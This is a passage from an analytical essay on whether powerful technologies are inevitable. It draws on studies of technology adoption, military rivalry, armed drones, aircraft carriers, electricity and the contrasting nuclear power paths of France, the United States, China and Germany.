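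The example shows that societies with the same problem do not always adopt the same solution. It is weaker evidence against the claim about direction, since wheeled transport did come to Mexico after the Spanish conquest. A determinist can call the gap a delay, although it lasted until after the Aztec state had fallen.

The wheel also shows that people can invent something without adopting it widely, since Mesoamericans invented it but did not adopt it for transport. On his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly distinguishes between the claim that somebody will inevitably make an invention at least once and the claim that people will inevitably adopt it widely. He thinks the first is trivial, because tinkerers will sooner or later build almost anything they can. Simultaneous discovery is evidence about invention, whereas a government deciding whether to use a technology needs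 evidence about adoption.

Drago's other examples give mixed support to Dafoe. Drago notes that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, and explains that they lacked the kind of competition that produced states elsewhere. This supports Dafoe, who would expect competition to produce similar institutions and its absence to allow variety. Convergence between truly isolated societies, however, must come from similar needs and the same laws of nature, because those societies could not have competed with each other.

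Listing civilisations also overstates the number of independent cases. Barnett and colleagues mention writing in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica, but Egypt had contact with Mesopotamia, and scholars still debate whether the idea of writing travelled between them. Fortier-Dubois counts three or four independent inventions of writing, which is enough to show that the idea was not a fluke but too few to support a general law about technology.

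### Substitutes and human cloning

Of the four premises, the one about failed bans bears most directly on governments. Barnett and colleagues have to explain why opponents of nuclear power did so well in the United States. They argue that a technology is easy to restrict when it has a substitute, meaning another technology that does much the same job at similar cost. A country without reactors can burn coal or gas. Nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute, they say, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The history of nuclear power and nuclear weapons can be used to test both claims.

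The argument improves the simple growth model of rivalry because a government should compare a technology with its best substitute, not with having nothing. If a technology adds 2 percentage points to annual growth and its best substitute adds 1.8, a country that uses the substitute instead will grow 0.2 points more slowly than an otherwise equal rival, and will take about 350 years to fall to half the rival's size. With no substitute, it would take about 35 years.

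The history of failed bans is weaker evidence. Barnett and colleagues say that Catholic monarchies used licensing and censorship against the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. Yet Protestantism remained small in Spain and Italy, where the authorities suppressed it. Their other cases are the British ban on machinery exports and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. In both, a government tried to stop others from getting a technology that already existed, so these cases show how hard it is to keep a technology from rivals but not whether a country can refuse it for itself.

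Human cloning troubles them most, and they admit that it looks like a counterexample. They answer that even a mature cloning industry would take decades or centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage. Cloning became feasible only about one human generation ago, so they think restraint on cloning so far shows little about technologies with immediate benefits.

This is reasonable, since a government that cloned a gifted scientist would have to wait for a child to grow up and could not be sure of getting another scientist. But if so, cloning does not support their thesis either. People may also have held back because the procedure is dangerous, few parents want it, or they find it wrong. The case at least suggests that states can leave a technology alone for a long time when its benefits arrive slowly, even if their governments are not especially strong-willed.

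### Speeding up the safer technology

Drago's most useful reply is a defence of differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He sees no reason why tools for attacking computers have to come before tools for defending them. Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and a defence against it is fifteen years away. A programme that brought the defence forward by six years would make it arrive first, even if both technologies were inevitable.

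His main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it before it could compete with fossil fuels, and solar power became cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. If, as the substitutes argument holds, a country can refuse a technology only when a good substitute exists, a government that wants more freedom can help create one.

A determinist could reply that solar panels would have become cheap eventually. That may be true, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a delay of several decades would have had lasting effects. The example of renewable energy shows that the order and timing of technological development are not fixed and that they matter, but it doesn't settle whether the world would have moved away from fossil fuels in the end.

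Drago also cites the Moon landings, which no company would have paid for at the time. They are a strange example against the power of competition, since the United States undertook them because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. But they show that rivals sometimes compete over a goal they have chosen rather than over the most profitable technology.

Speeding up a technology is also easier than preventing it. One government or company can fund a technology and bring it forward, but preventing it requires everyone capable of building it to hold back. Nearly all of Drago's successes are cases of speeding a technology up. Barnett and colleagues already accept that people can do this, so these cases contradict their claims about order more than their claim that nobody can permanently prevent a powerful technology.

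Drago hopes to steer AI in the same way, towards tools that make workers more productive and away from systems that replace them. Writing in 2025, he could say that such tools were more useful than autonomous agents, but that advantage has since shrunk. Aaronson describes a November 2026 paper by three computer scientists that solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model, whose work they checked and simplified. People still had a role, but a smaller one than Drago's plan requires in the long run.

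Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which works on AI models aligned to individual users. Drago argues that people who truly thought automation inevitable would not need to recruit anyone, but they could also recruit because they want it to come sooner, as Barnett and colleagues say they do. Still, if progress depends on a few scarce engineers, their choices affect the timing.

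### Single events and social settings

Other critics emphasise how much can depend on one person. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Nobody knows whether a different judgement would have led to nuclear war. If it had, the war could have set technology back by generations.

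This possibility refutes the literal claim that choices make no difference to the course of technology. Barnett and colleagues could limit their claim to cases where civilisation survives, and Petrov's decision would then be little evidence about which inventions people eventually make. But governments want to secure survival most of all, so they can hardly treat it as a minor condition.

The same critics argue that an invention's effects depend on the society around it. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, while European printers needed only a small alphabet. The technology therefore spread faster and had larger effects in Europe. The difference eventually faded, and computers now handle both scripts easily. Here too, the social setting affected the technology's timing and consequences more than its direction.

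Social forces can also determine a technology's form. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says electric refrigerators beat gas ones because of the electric power industry's influence, though kitchens would have had refrigerators either way. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, go further, writing that their field has conclusively rejected technological determinism, which they define as the idea that technology alone shapes society. But Barnett and colleagues do not hold that view, since economic incentives are central to their argument.

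Even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about can matter. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller largely accepts technological determinism and thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire. But Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller also points out that an inevitable outcome can be delayed for a very long time, as when water stays frozen on a mountain before it reaches the valley. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, similarly suspects that major technologies tend to appear in one way or another, but thinks policy can have a large effect on their timing, sequence and details.

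### When is "eventually"?

Drago's most serious charge is that nobody could prove the Mechanize thesis wrong. If a society adopts a technology late, defenders of the thesis can say that "eventually" sets no deadline. If nobody adopts it, they can say that its advantage cannot have been decisive. They would then be judging a technology's usefulness by whether people adopted it and explaining its adoption by its usefulness.

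The charge is fair against the version with no time limit. It is less fair against the narrower claim about quick and overwhelming advantages, because researchers can measure an advantage without first looking at who adopted the technology. They would have to fix several things in advance:

- **The size of the advantage.** For example, the technology adds at least 2 percentage points to annual growth, or makes an army likely to beat an equally large one that lacks it.
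- **The lack of substitutes.** No alternative does the same job for less than, say, one and a half times the cost.
- **The time limit.** At least 90 percent of the states that can afford the technology adopt it within 20 years of its first successful use.

They would also have to define adoption so that a single pilot project does not count as a national industry. The thresholds are partly arbitrary, but choosing them before looking at the results matters more.

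Suppose that 20 states could afford a technology that met these conditions, and that six still lacked it after 20 years. If each state had a 90 percent chance of adopting it, six or more holdouts would occur only about 1 percent of the time. That would be strong evidence against the thesis if the states had decided independently, but weaker evidence if they had copied one another, so researchers would want to examine several technologies. They should also check whether states refuse technologies with good substitutes more often, as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

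The prediction that a nation without AI will quickly fall far behind also needs numbers. If it means that the nation's economy will be two-thirds the size of an initially equal rival's within ten years, AI would have to add about 4 percentage points to the rival's annual growth. Virtually every country has chatbot users, so economists will struggle to find one that has refused AI completely. They will have to compare countries that use it heavily with similar countries that use it little.

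## Do states under more competition adopt faster, and who adopts well?

Researchers can compare heavy and light users of older technologies directly, because governments and companies have counted telephones, tractors and kilometres of railway for up to two centuries. Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at The Economist, used such records in *Technological Change and the International System* to test whether rivalry speeds up adoption. They wanted to explain why many countries adopt many technologies at the same time. They argue that these waves of adoption come when states are more equal in power, because more states then have rivals about as strong as themselves.

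### Measuring adoption and competition

Milner and Solstad extended an existing dataset by about 16,000 observations. The result covers 20 technologies in almost 170 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each technology, country and year, they calculated how fast its use was growing:

adoption rate = ln(units per person this year) − ln(units per person last year)

They stopped tracking a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most. Otherwise, a country that sent fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would have looked like a failed adopter.

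To measure competition, they took each state's share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The average of these six shares, π, stands for the state's share of world power. They then used a standard index of how concentrated power is among n states:

C = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

C is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. With ten states, it would be about 0.22 if one state held 30 percent of the power and the others shared the rest equally, and about 0.44 if one state held half. The actual value ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period. Milner and Solstad treat a low C as a sign of strong competition, and found that periods of low C had more wars, more military disputes and higher military spending.

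### Why a government would respond

Their model starts with domestic politics. Established firms stand to lose from a new technology, so they offer the government money, votes or other support to block it. Consumers offer support to let it in. The government then chooses how much to help the technology, from s = 0 (blocking it) to s = 1 (full support).

With probability p, the country next gets into a dispute with a foreign state. The rival's strength is equally likely to lie anywhere between −γ and γ, so a large γ means that states are very unequal. If each side has a good enough chance of winning to justify the cost of a fight, both escalate. Otherwise the weaker side backs down. The government ends up choosing the s that maximises

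3V(s, τ) + f(s) + c(s)

V is what the country can expect from disputes abroad, f is the firms' interest, which falls as s rises, and c is the consumers' interest, which rises with s. V counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all suffer if the country loses. The competitiveness of the international system is τ = p/γ. When τ is high, disputes are more likely or potential rivals are closer together in strength, so a small improvement in technology moves the country ahead of more of them. The government therefore supports new technology more, and firms resist it less because they too would suffer from a defeat.

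The model assumes that new technology makes a country harder to beat, which is more plausible for railways than for televisions. Milner and Solstad checked this by leaving out televisions and cash machines, the two technologies they thought least useful in a conflict. The relationship between competition and adoption became about 20 percent stronger, as the theory predicts.

### How large is the effect?

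When C fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected adoption rate rose about 31 percent, from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. At the higher rate, the use of a technology per person doubles in about 12 years instead of about 16. Changes of similar size in a country's political regime, or in its exposure to civil or foreign war, had smaller effects.

The relationship held among major and minor powers, inside and outside Europe, and in the twentieth century alone. It also held when Milner and Solstad dropped whole groups of technologies, such as communications, and when they accounted for the Cold War, the years after each world war, military spending and the pace of invention. Because steel production and energy use are partly signs of technology, Milner and Solstad recalculated C without those two measures. They also recalculated it for each country without that country's own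 resources. The results barely changed.

They used Granger tests to see whether changes in concentration or adoption came first. These tests check whether the past of one series improves predictions of another that already use the second series' own past. Past changes in concentration helped predict adoption, but past adoption did not help predict concentration. Two other statistical methods for separating cause from effect also mostly supported their theory.

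### Fear, supply or something else?

The main test uses 82,567 observations, but it provides less evidence than that number suggests. Concentration (C) has the same value for every country in a given year, so the test relies on fewer than 200 values of C, and those from neighbouring years are similar. Milner and Solstad also tested 188 yearly world averages and again found a clear relationship. But when they controlled for the world's average level of democracy, the estimated effect of concentration fell by more than a third. Another slow trend that they did not include, such as the growth of trade, could explain some of the remaining effect.

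The study also doesn't show that governments adopted technology because they feared attack. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that supply may also matter. When a few states hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to keep a technology from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology during the Cold War. When power is more even, sellers compete and buyers can get what they want more easily. Milner and Solstad think demand mattered more, since states seldom tried to restrict most of the 20 technologies. But their direct evidence of fear is weaker. Countries adopted faster when their neighbours' military spending rose, but a typical rise went with an increase of well under half a percentage point a year, and foreign wars had no clear effect.

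To understand governments' motives better, they examined Sweden's first railways. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had spent more than 25 years debating and rejecting state funding for railways. Private attempts had failed, and opponents warned, among other things, that railways would spread cholera. The Crimean War began that October and dominated the parliamentary session that opened in November. Parliament soon approved large public investments. Members already knew that railways could move troops, but defence had become more urgent. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications.

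The Swedish case is good evidence that fear of war can overcome domestic resistance, but weaker evidence for the theory about the balance of power. Between 1845 and 1853, C fell by only a third of a standard deviation, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The war itself probably had a much larger effect. The Swedes could also choose how to organize the system. They gave the main lines to the state and helped private companies borrow for others, and the historian Modig, whom Milner and Solstad quote, thought this public system was not predetermined.

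Milner and Solstad try to explain when adoption speeds up across the world, and they say they do not explain why some countries adopt faster than others. Their predictors together account for only about 9 percent of the variation in how fast a country took up a particular technology in a given year. They cite the economists Comin and Hobijn's estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how technologies spread. The two figures measure different things, but a government trying to predict its country's success would learn more from domestic politics than from the world balance of power.

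### Who gets armed drones?

Studies of armed drones can more easily separate the effects of fear and supply, because only a few countries sold armed drones at first. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, found that states facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, as the fear explanation predicts. But a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated ones.

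*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examines which states pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to do both. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do so, because China had begun to export armed drones. States seeking higher status were also more likely to pursue them, which suggests that prestige matters as well as security.

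The spread of armed drones shows how much one new seller can affect adoption. Horowitz and colleagues (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, counted three countries with armed drones before 2011 and 18 more that acquired them from 2011 to 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought them from China, according to the version of the article in Al Majalla. Only France bought them from the United States, which restricted exports under a 1987 agreement on missile technology. Wars in Libya, Syria and Yemen may have raised demand in the same years, but China's looser export conditions explain more directly why non-democracies moved ahead of democracies.

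Demand has grown since then. In *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes much higher rates of production and export than before. It attributes them to current wars and to states that want to refill or enlarge their arsenals. The evidence therefore supports both explanations, that threats make states want drones and that supply affects which of those states get them and when.

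### Why did Britain fall behind with the aircraft carrier?

Even states that want a technology and can get it do not use it equally well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who worked on the drone studies, explains this with adoption-capacity theory, in which adoption capacity is the money, skills and organisation a state needs to use a technology effectively. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) describes two kinds of obstacle.

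One constraint on adoption is financial. The more each unit of a technology costs, the fewer states can afford it. Technologies that also have commercial uses tend to spread faster, because companies develop them and copy each other. Merchants wanted railways to ship goods, so dense networks soon spread around the world and no army could keep a lasting lead. Stealth technology has only military uses and is expensive and complex, so few states can imitate it.

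The other obstacle is organisational, since a new way of fighting may require armed forces to rethink their main task or threaten the status of the officers who lead them. Rich, established powers benefit most from technologies that are expensive but fit existing habits. They may fail to adopt one that requires deep reorganisation, while a newer rival succeeds.

The aircraft carrier illustrates both obstacles. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but that navy was also the best in the world at using battleships, and its admirals saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes that could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and attack on its own, which transformed naval warfare.

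All three countries had strong naval rivals, so a difference in pressure is unlikely to explain the result. Arms limits did not hold Britain back either, since the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed it as much carrier tonnage as the United States and more than Japan. Britain's other handicap was also organisational. In 1918 it put its naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, which took control of them away from the navy that would have to use them.

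Other countries struggled to operate carriers even after everyone knew how best to use them, because a crew has to launch and recover aircraft from a moving ship while coordinating with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to become competent.

Leading in one technology does not guarantee adopting the next. Horowitz gives the example of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself, which the American military declined to fund further. He contrasts it with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. Maven met less resistance because it did not threaten any high-status job. Similarly, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, by a former army aviation officer, predicts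 that AI will spread more easily in intelligence analysis and decision support than in autonomous machines.

Adoption-capacity theory can become circular if we call a state incapable whenever it fails to adopt a technology. Horowitz sees this risk in explanations that rely on a military's culture, since it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried. He suggests that researchers could check beforehand whether armed forces spend a lot on research, are relatively young, and define their main task broadly, all of which should make it easier to adapt. The Royal Navy of 1918 would have scored poorly on at least the last two.

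### Spreading a technology or inventing it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021) that a country's rise to great power depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology than on whether it dominates a leading sector. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across most of the economy and keeps improving. Spreading one takes decades and depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on producing a few brilliant inventors. The usual account emphasises leading sectors instead. In that account, a country invents something important, dominates a fast-growing industry such as cotton or steel, and earns large profits before others catch up.

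Ding tested the two accounts against three periods:

| Challenger and period | Famous inventions or industries | What had to spread | Key skills | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1780–1840 | Spinning machines, cotton | Iron machinery, factories | Mechanics | Overtook France and the Netherlands |
| United States, 1870–1914 | Steel, cars | Interchangeable parts, electricity | Mechanical engineers | Overtook Britain |
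| Japan, late 20th century | Semiconductors, consumer electronics | Computers | Software engineers, computer scientists | Did not overtake the United States |

*From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's later book, notes that British productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after the famous spinning machines appeared. A theory based on quick profits from a few inventions would predict an earlier rise.

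Japan is the most informative case because the two accounts predict different results there. By the 1980s, it led the world in several of the most promising industries, so according to the leading-sector account, it should have overtaken the United States. But American companies used computers more widely. In 2000–05, the United States still had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan.

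Three cases cannot rule out other causes. Japan's growth also suffered from the collapse of its property and share prices in the early 1990s and from an ageing population. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said he was asking how technology brought about Britain's economic lead, if it was the driving force, and was not offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise.

The American case also suggests that a country can adopt technology very well without facing an especially serious threat. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States had an ocean on either side and no strong neighbour, so it faced less danger of invasion than any great power in Europe. Yet it spread the new technologies through its economy better than they did. This does not contradict Milner and Solstad, whose theory is about how fast the world as a whole adopts new technologies.

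### Electricity and the Russian army

Military strength can depend on the same slow spread through the economy. In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe studied how armed forces adopted electricity from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War. They found that its effects were broad, came late, and depended heavily on civilian industry.

Electricity changed war through searchlights, telephones, radio and the control of ships' guns. Contemporaries had expected electrical weapons. In 1889 one journal imagined engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and in 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores. Electric machinery in factories also helped the United States mass-produce more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

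These changes took decades. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy received wireless telegraphs in 1900 but still had only a patchy global network in 1914. The American navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers feared losing authority over their own ships.

Armed forces also had to compete with companies for skilled workers. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the American army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army's coastal forts ran on direct current while civilian industry moved to alternating current. Separate systems became so expensive that the army eventually adopted the civilian standard.

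Russia shows how a weak civilian industry could limit a military's adoption of new technology. Its military tried hard to promote electrification by training scientists, paying for research and foreign travel, subsidising domestic firms and testing new equipment. It had some success, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian navy's experts on electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported vital parts, which its factories could not replace when war cut off the imports.

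Poor communications contributed to Russia's defeat at Tannenberg in August 1914. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could learn their marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

Russia's poverty or its officers' dislike of new technology might explain its difficulty with electricity. To check, Ding and Dafoe compared electricity with submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia did far better with submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912 and began the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some of which matched the best foreign ones. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels during the war, and one class of Russian submarine sank eight in 1916–17. General backwardness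 therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect, since a poor country may find it easier to pay for 18 submarines than to equip an entire army with telephones. Ding and Dafoe also note the limits of a single case.

Their findings challenge one of Horowitz's predictions. He thought that if commercial companies drove progress in AI, its military uses might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that a military has not adopted electricity just because it has bought a dynamo, and that general-purpose technologies favour countries with strong civilian industries. Each view may hold for different technologies. A state can buy an armed drone ready-made from China, along with training and spare parts, but it cannot so easily import a workforce of electricians. Fink and his colleagues found a similar gap with new civilian technologies,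 which now reach poor countries quickly, though people there still use them much less.

### Does competition also choose the institutions?

Rivalry can set a government's goal, but the country's institutions determine how fast it reaches that goal and whether it succeeds. The Russian military wanted electricity as much as the British did, and the Soviet navy wanted working carriers. In the S-curve of diffusion, pressure mainly raises the share of states that eventually adopt a technology, while institutions have more influence on how fast each state adopts it.

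The division is only approximate. If Milner and Solstad are right, competition also speeds up adoption around the world. It can change institutions too, as Sweden's parliament showed in 1853. The political scientist Mark Taylor, whose work Milner and Solstad build on, calls it "creative insecurity" when a government fears foreign threats more than it fears its opponents at home. He argues that a government will overcome domestic resistance to new technology only under this condition. Two governments facing the same foreign threat may therefore act differently because one is more afraid of its landowners or its generals.

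Supporters of Dafoe's theory can reasonably reply that although institutions explain which states adopt poorly and lose, competition makes those states change or disappear, so over time it should remove bad institutions too. For example, Russia's defeats helped bring down the tsar in 1917. The Soviet government that eventually replaced him made electrification a national priority, and by 1930 Russia produced as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

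This is plausible over a century or more, but selection acts on whole states rather than on their record with a single technology. Japan was one of the world's two best users of carriers, but by 1945 it had lost its fleet, its empire and, for several years, its independence. Britain misjudged the carrier but was on the winning side. The Soviet Union never mastered carriers but remained a superpower for more than four decades. A state's size, allies and other weapons can matter more than how well it adopts any one technology.

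Economic selection is also slow. In the earlier growth model, if poor institutions limit a country to a 1-percentage-point gain in annual growth while an initially equal rival gains 2, the country would take about 69 years to fall to half its rival's size. A government in that position has time to train engineers or reform its army, unless a war comes first, as it did for Russia in 1914.

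## What do nuclear power and nuclear weapons show?

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Within twenty years, governments had used this discovery to generate electricity and build weapons. Reactors keep the chain reaction of splitting atoms steady and use its heat to generate power, while bombs let it grow into an explosion. The two technologies rely on the same physics and some of the same factories, but it is much easier to find a substitute for a reactor than for a bomb.

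Nuclear power and nuclear weapons are therefore a good test of Barnett and colleagues' argument that states can easily restrict a technology only if it has a substitute. If they are right, countries should differ widely over nuclear power, and nearly every state that can build nuclear weapons should have built them.

### Four national paths in nuclear power

France, the United States, China and Germany have all had the skills to build reactors, but they rely on them to very different degrees. The table combines figures from *Nuclear Power Status 2024*, by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with later ones from *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group that takes much of its data from the IAEA.

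| Country | Main building period | Reactors, end of 2024 | Reactors, late 2026 | Under construction, late 2026 | Share of electricity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1975–1990 | 57 | 57 | 0 | 68.1% |
| United States | 1967–1990 | 94 | 94 | 0 | 17.7% |
| China | Since 1991 | 57 | 65 | 39 | 5.0% |
| Germany | 1960s–1980s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

France turned to nuclear power because it had little fuel of its own. According to the IAEA's *France* (2018), imports covered 38 percent of the country's energy use in 1960 and more than 75 percent by 1973. That autumn Arab oil producers cut their output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. In 1974 Pierre Messmer's government responded with a plan to build reactors rapidly. EDF, the state electricity company, ordered 16 that year, as many as in all previous years combined. France built 52 reactors between 1975 and 1990, according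 to CleanTechnica's *These 5 Countries Have 71% of World’s Nuclear Power Capacity* (2025). The nuclear share of French electricity rose from 24 percent in 1980 to 75 percent in 1990.

The same oil shock put less pressure on France's neighbours. Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* points out that Britain and West Germany had plenty of coal, and Britain expected North Sea oil from 1975. Both built reactors, but neither came close to the French share.

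Germany later gave up nuclear power. According to DW's *Germany shuts down its last nuclear power stations*, 19 units supplied up to a third of the country's electricity at their peak, but hundreds of thousands of people protested against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*, from the federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE), records how often the policy changed. A 2002 law limited each plant to about 32 years of operation. In 2010 the government added 8 years for older plants and 14 for newer ones. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, it cancelled the extension within months and set a closing date for every plant.

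Germany's nuclear exit then survived a severe energy crisis. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas became scarce, the government kept the last three reactors running for only three and a half extra months, until 15 April 2023. OSW's *It is official* describes this as the only adjustment to the policy. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that the phase-out cost about 12 billion dollars a year, mostly because Germany burned more coal and the air pollution killed people. The loss of life was heavy, but the estimated cost was only about 0.3 percent of German output. Because it stayed roughly the same each year, it would not make Germany fall further and further behind its rivals.

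The United States largely stopped building nuclear reactors without ever deciding to leave nuclear power. Utilities cancelled around a hundred planned reactors from the 1970s onwards as electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. A revival in the 2000s stalled after Fukushima and the discovery of cheap gas, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why some nations choose nuclear power*. The second of two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia joined the grid in 2024, years late and far over budget.

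China now builds most of the world's reactors. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* reports that nine of the ten reactors started in 2025 were in China. The agency expects Chinese capacity to reach 100 gigawatts by around 2030, slightly more than the United States has now. Yet nuclear power still provides only a twentieth of China's electricity, because the country has built even more coal, hydroelectric, wind and solar power. China's rivalry with the United States has not made the two countries' electricity systems alike.

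### Why do countries build reactors?

*Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2012), a statistical study of reactor construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000, found that countries built reactors mainly to meet growing demand for energy and make their supply more secure. The evidence did not support the suspicion that they wanted civilian reactors to help a weapons programme. Major accidents made countries much less likely to build reactors, especially democracies and countries that had not invested in nuclear power before.

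Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, asked when a country would connect its first sizable commercial reactor to the grid. They left out countries whose grids were too small for one and countries that had never stated an interest in nuclear power. This left 79 countries, 34 of them with nuclear power, which they followed from 1950 to 2018. They estimated the probability p that a country would start in a given year from this equation:

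ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X

X stands for conditions such as the size of the economy, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of starting. If a country has a 1 percent chance of starting in a given year, its odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by ten raises the chance to about 9 percent.

| Condition | Estimated effect on the odds of a first reactor |
|---|---|
| Rapid growth in electricity demand | More than 10 times as high |
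| Heavy dependence on imported fuel | 3 times as high |
| Larger economy (by one standard deviation) | 2 times as high |
| Foreign policy close to that of the United States | Up to 50% higher |
| More liberalised electricity market | 50% lower |

In a simpler version of Brutschin and colleagues' model, countries pursuing nuclear weapons had five times the odds of introducing nuclear power, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for the size of the economy and other national conditions. Countries with large economies were more likely to want both technologies. Italy, Germany, Japan and Canada built reactors without building bombs. Military rivalry still gave some countries a head start, which helps explain why the Soviet Union had nuclear power before Germany and Italy, which were more technologically advanced.

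The spread of nuclear power also depended on which countries were willing to sell reactors. Canada, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia supplied most other countries' first reactors, largely along Cold War alliance lines. By the early 1990s, almost every country with fast-growing electricity demand and the means to start a nuclear power program had already started one. Only China, Pakistan and Romania connected their first sizable reactors to the grid between 1990 and 2010.

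The findings support the substitutes argument in an unexpected way. The worldwide growth of gas, wind and solar power did little to explain which countries started nuclear power programs. But dependence on imported fuel mattered a great deal, and major fuel exporters such as Australia and Norway did without nuclear power despite being rich. A country's own fuel reserves seem to have affected its choice more than the state of competing technologies worldwide.

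The two studies disagree about accidents, which Brutschin and colleagues found to have only a minor effect. They looked only at countries' first reactors and counted an accident as affecting the year it happened and the next two. An accident that led a country to cancel its fifth reactor, or to hesitate for a decade, would barely show up in their results. They also acknowledge that they could not measure ideology and that their study does not explain why countries later leave nuclear power. Austria built a reactor but never switched it on, because voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum.

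### Reactor type, ownership and fuel

Rivalry influenced the design of nuclear power reactors more than the wide differences between countries suggest. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and developed one cooled by ordinary water under pressure. In a 1990 article on technological lock-in, the economist Robin Cowan argued that this early support gave water-cooled reactors a lead that other designs never made up, although water-cooled reactors may not have been the best choice for power stations.

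France first built gas-cooled reactors that ran on natural uranium and so needed no enrichment. By the late 1960s French officials had concluded that these could not compete, and in 1969 they decided to build water-cooled reactors under an American licence. France gradually regained control over the design. Its manufacturer negotiated a looser agreement in 1981 and then developed a fully French model. Competition made one type of reactor dominant without eliminating the alternatives. Canada kept its own design, which uses natural uranium and heavy water. Its 17 reactors supplied 13 percent of the country's electricity in 2025.

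Governments had more choice over who owned the industry. According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, the American Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and operate power stations, while the government still owned the nuclear material and regulated the plants. In 1957 Congress capped what the companies would have to pay after an accident. France gave one state company control of all its nuclear plants, and China relies on several state-owned companies. All three arrangements have produced large nuclear industries.

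French central control made it easier to build the same reactor model repeatedly, which saved money but spread design flaws. In December 2021 inspectors found corrosion in a safety pipe at one plant, and EDF eventually identified 12 reactors of two related types as the most vulnerable. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France* (2026) reports that French reactors produced 282 terawatt-hours in 2022, compared with a ten-year average of 395. Planned maintenance delayed by the pandemic and strikes also contributed to the shortfall. EDF lost a record 17.9 billion euros that year, during an energy crisis that nuclear power was supposed to protect France against.

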